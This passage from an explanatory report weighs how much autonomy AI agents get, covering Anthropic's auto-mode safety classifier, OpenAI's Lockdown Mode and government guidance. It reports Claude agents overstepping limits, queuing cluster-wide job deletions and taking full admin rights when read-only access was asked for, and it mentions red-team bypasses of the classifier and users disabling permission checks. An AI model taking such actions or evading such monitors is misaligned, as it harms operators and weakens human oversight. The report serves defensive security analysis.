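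The last row covers both an €80 refund and the deletion of a company's servers. Incidents at Anthropic show how large an infrastructure mistake can be, apparently even without an attacker. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier stopped both. An account without permission to delete the jobs would have prevented the deletions without a classifier.

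### What leading products allow

Coding products allow more than the table does. After making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The classifier then decides whether to approve actions in many kinds of work besides coding. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets or code to an outside party. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

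Auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, which is the main difference from the first row. After Rehberger reported getting past the classifier, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, endorsed the advice to use a sandbox. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that sandboxing is also optional in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its sandbox is an imperfect boundary but materially limits what the model can reach.

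OpenAI offers a much stricter setting for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February and its extension to personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode and deep research, and it limits web browsing to stored copies of pages so that a hijacked model can't send data to an attacker by requesting a web address. Personal accounts also lose shopping agents and the connection to financial accounts. An injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that data could still leak through connected apps or newly discovered techniques.

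The setting removes one part of the trifecta, but also much of the agent's usefulness. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data and considers it unnecessary for most users. Willison approves of the design because it relies on fixed software rules that a hijacked model can't override. He also infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably protect users against a determined data thief.

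For organisations that use Lockdown Mode with connected apps, OpenAI ranks an app's actions partly by who can see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data than writing to it, and writing is riskiest when an attacker might see what the agent wrote. By this standard, the refund assistant could add a note to an internal claim record more freely than it could reply to the claimant, although both involve writing.

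Outside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI leaves more of the decision to users. Programmers can let its coding agent, Codex, use the internet and can restrict it to a list of websites. The settings page marks this access as an "Elevated Risk", and Lockdown Mode doesn't affect it. In the Atlas browser, users can run the agent logged out of their accounts, which fits the judgement on research. Atlas also asks before purchases and emails, so it is stricter about small purchases than the table. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it described a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user looks at another tab. Willison tried this on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept working on both.

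### What security agencies recommend

Government agencies are more cautious than the makers of these products. On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published joint guidance with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the NCSC. CISA (2026) introduced it with a warning that agents' autonomy creates risks such as privilege escalation and gaps in accountability. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) summarises the advice as deploying agents incrementally, limiting them to low-risk tasks and keeping them under human oversight with strict privilege controls.

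The agencies also want high-impact actions to keep requiring human approval, as Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes them telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Like Meta, they base their advice on the current state of the technology.

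This supports the table's limits on large payments and infrastructure. Small refunds would probably count as low-risk if the company capped them. Unattended coding is harder to classify because the risk is low when the agent can damage only a copy of the code, but not when it has access to live systems. OWASP's advice from August to restrict what a model's outputs can reach and David C's preference for safeguards that don't rely on a language model are consistent with this. None of this advice specifies an amount of money or an attack success rate above which a person must approve an action, so each organisation has to choose its own threshold.

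### Raising the limit under competitive pressure

Companies can safely raise an agent's limit if they give its checks better information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository was public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. In a new test on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

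A refund check would improve in the same way if it could look up the bank accounts payroll has on file. The company could then allow larger payments to those accounts while still asking a person about new ones. It could also raise the limit by verifying approvals or allowing more time to cancel a payment. OpenAI plans to remove its "Elevated Risk" labels from features once it judges that better safeguards make them suitable for general use.

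Competition can increase agents' autonomy without making them safer. Anthropic reports that in organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, people who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, but a company that believes the figure will be reluctant to make its programmers approve every command while its competitors don't. Fogel told Infosecurity Europe that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. *The Economist*, in a passage that Willison quotes, accused developers of releasing powerful tools with the trifecta built in.

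Users loosen the limits too. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. A looser default that people keep may therefore protect them better than a strict one they switch off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

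Competitive pressure also makes the record of past losses misleading. If attacks are rare, a company that gives its agents too much freedom may outperform its cautious competitors for years before anything goes wrong. Its success will look like evidence that their caution was unnecessary, even if a single attack could cost more than it has gained.

Some limits hold up better than others under this pressure. An employee in a hurry can click through an approval request or turn off Lockdown Mode for one chat, but has to ask the finance department to raise a monthly cap that the payment software enforces.
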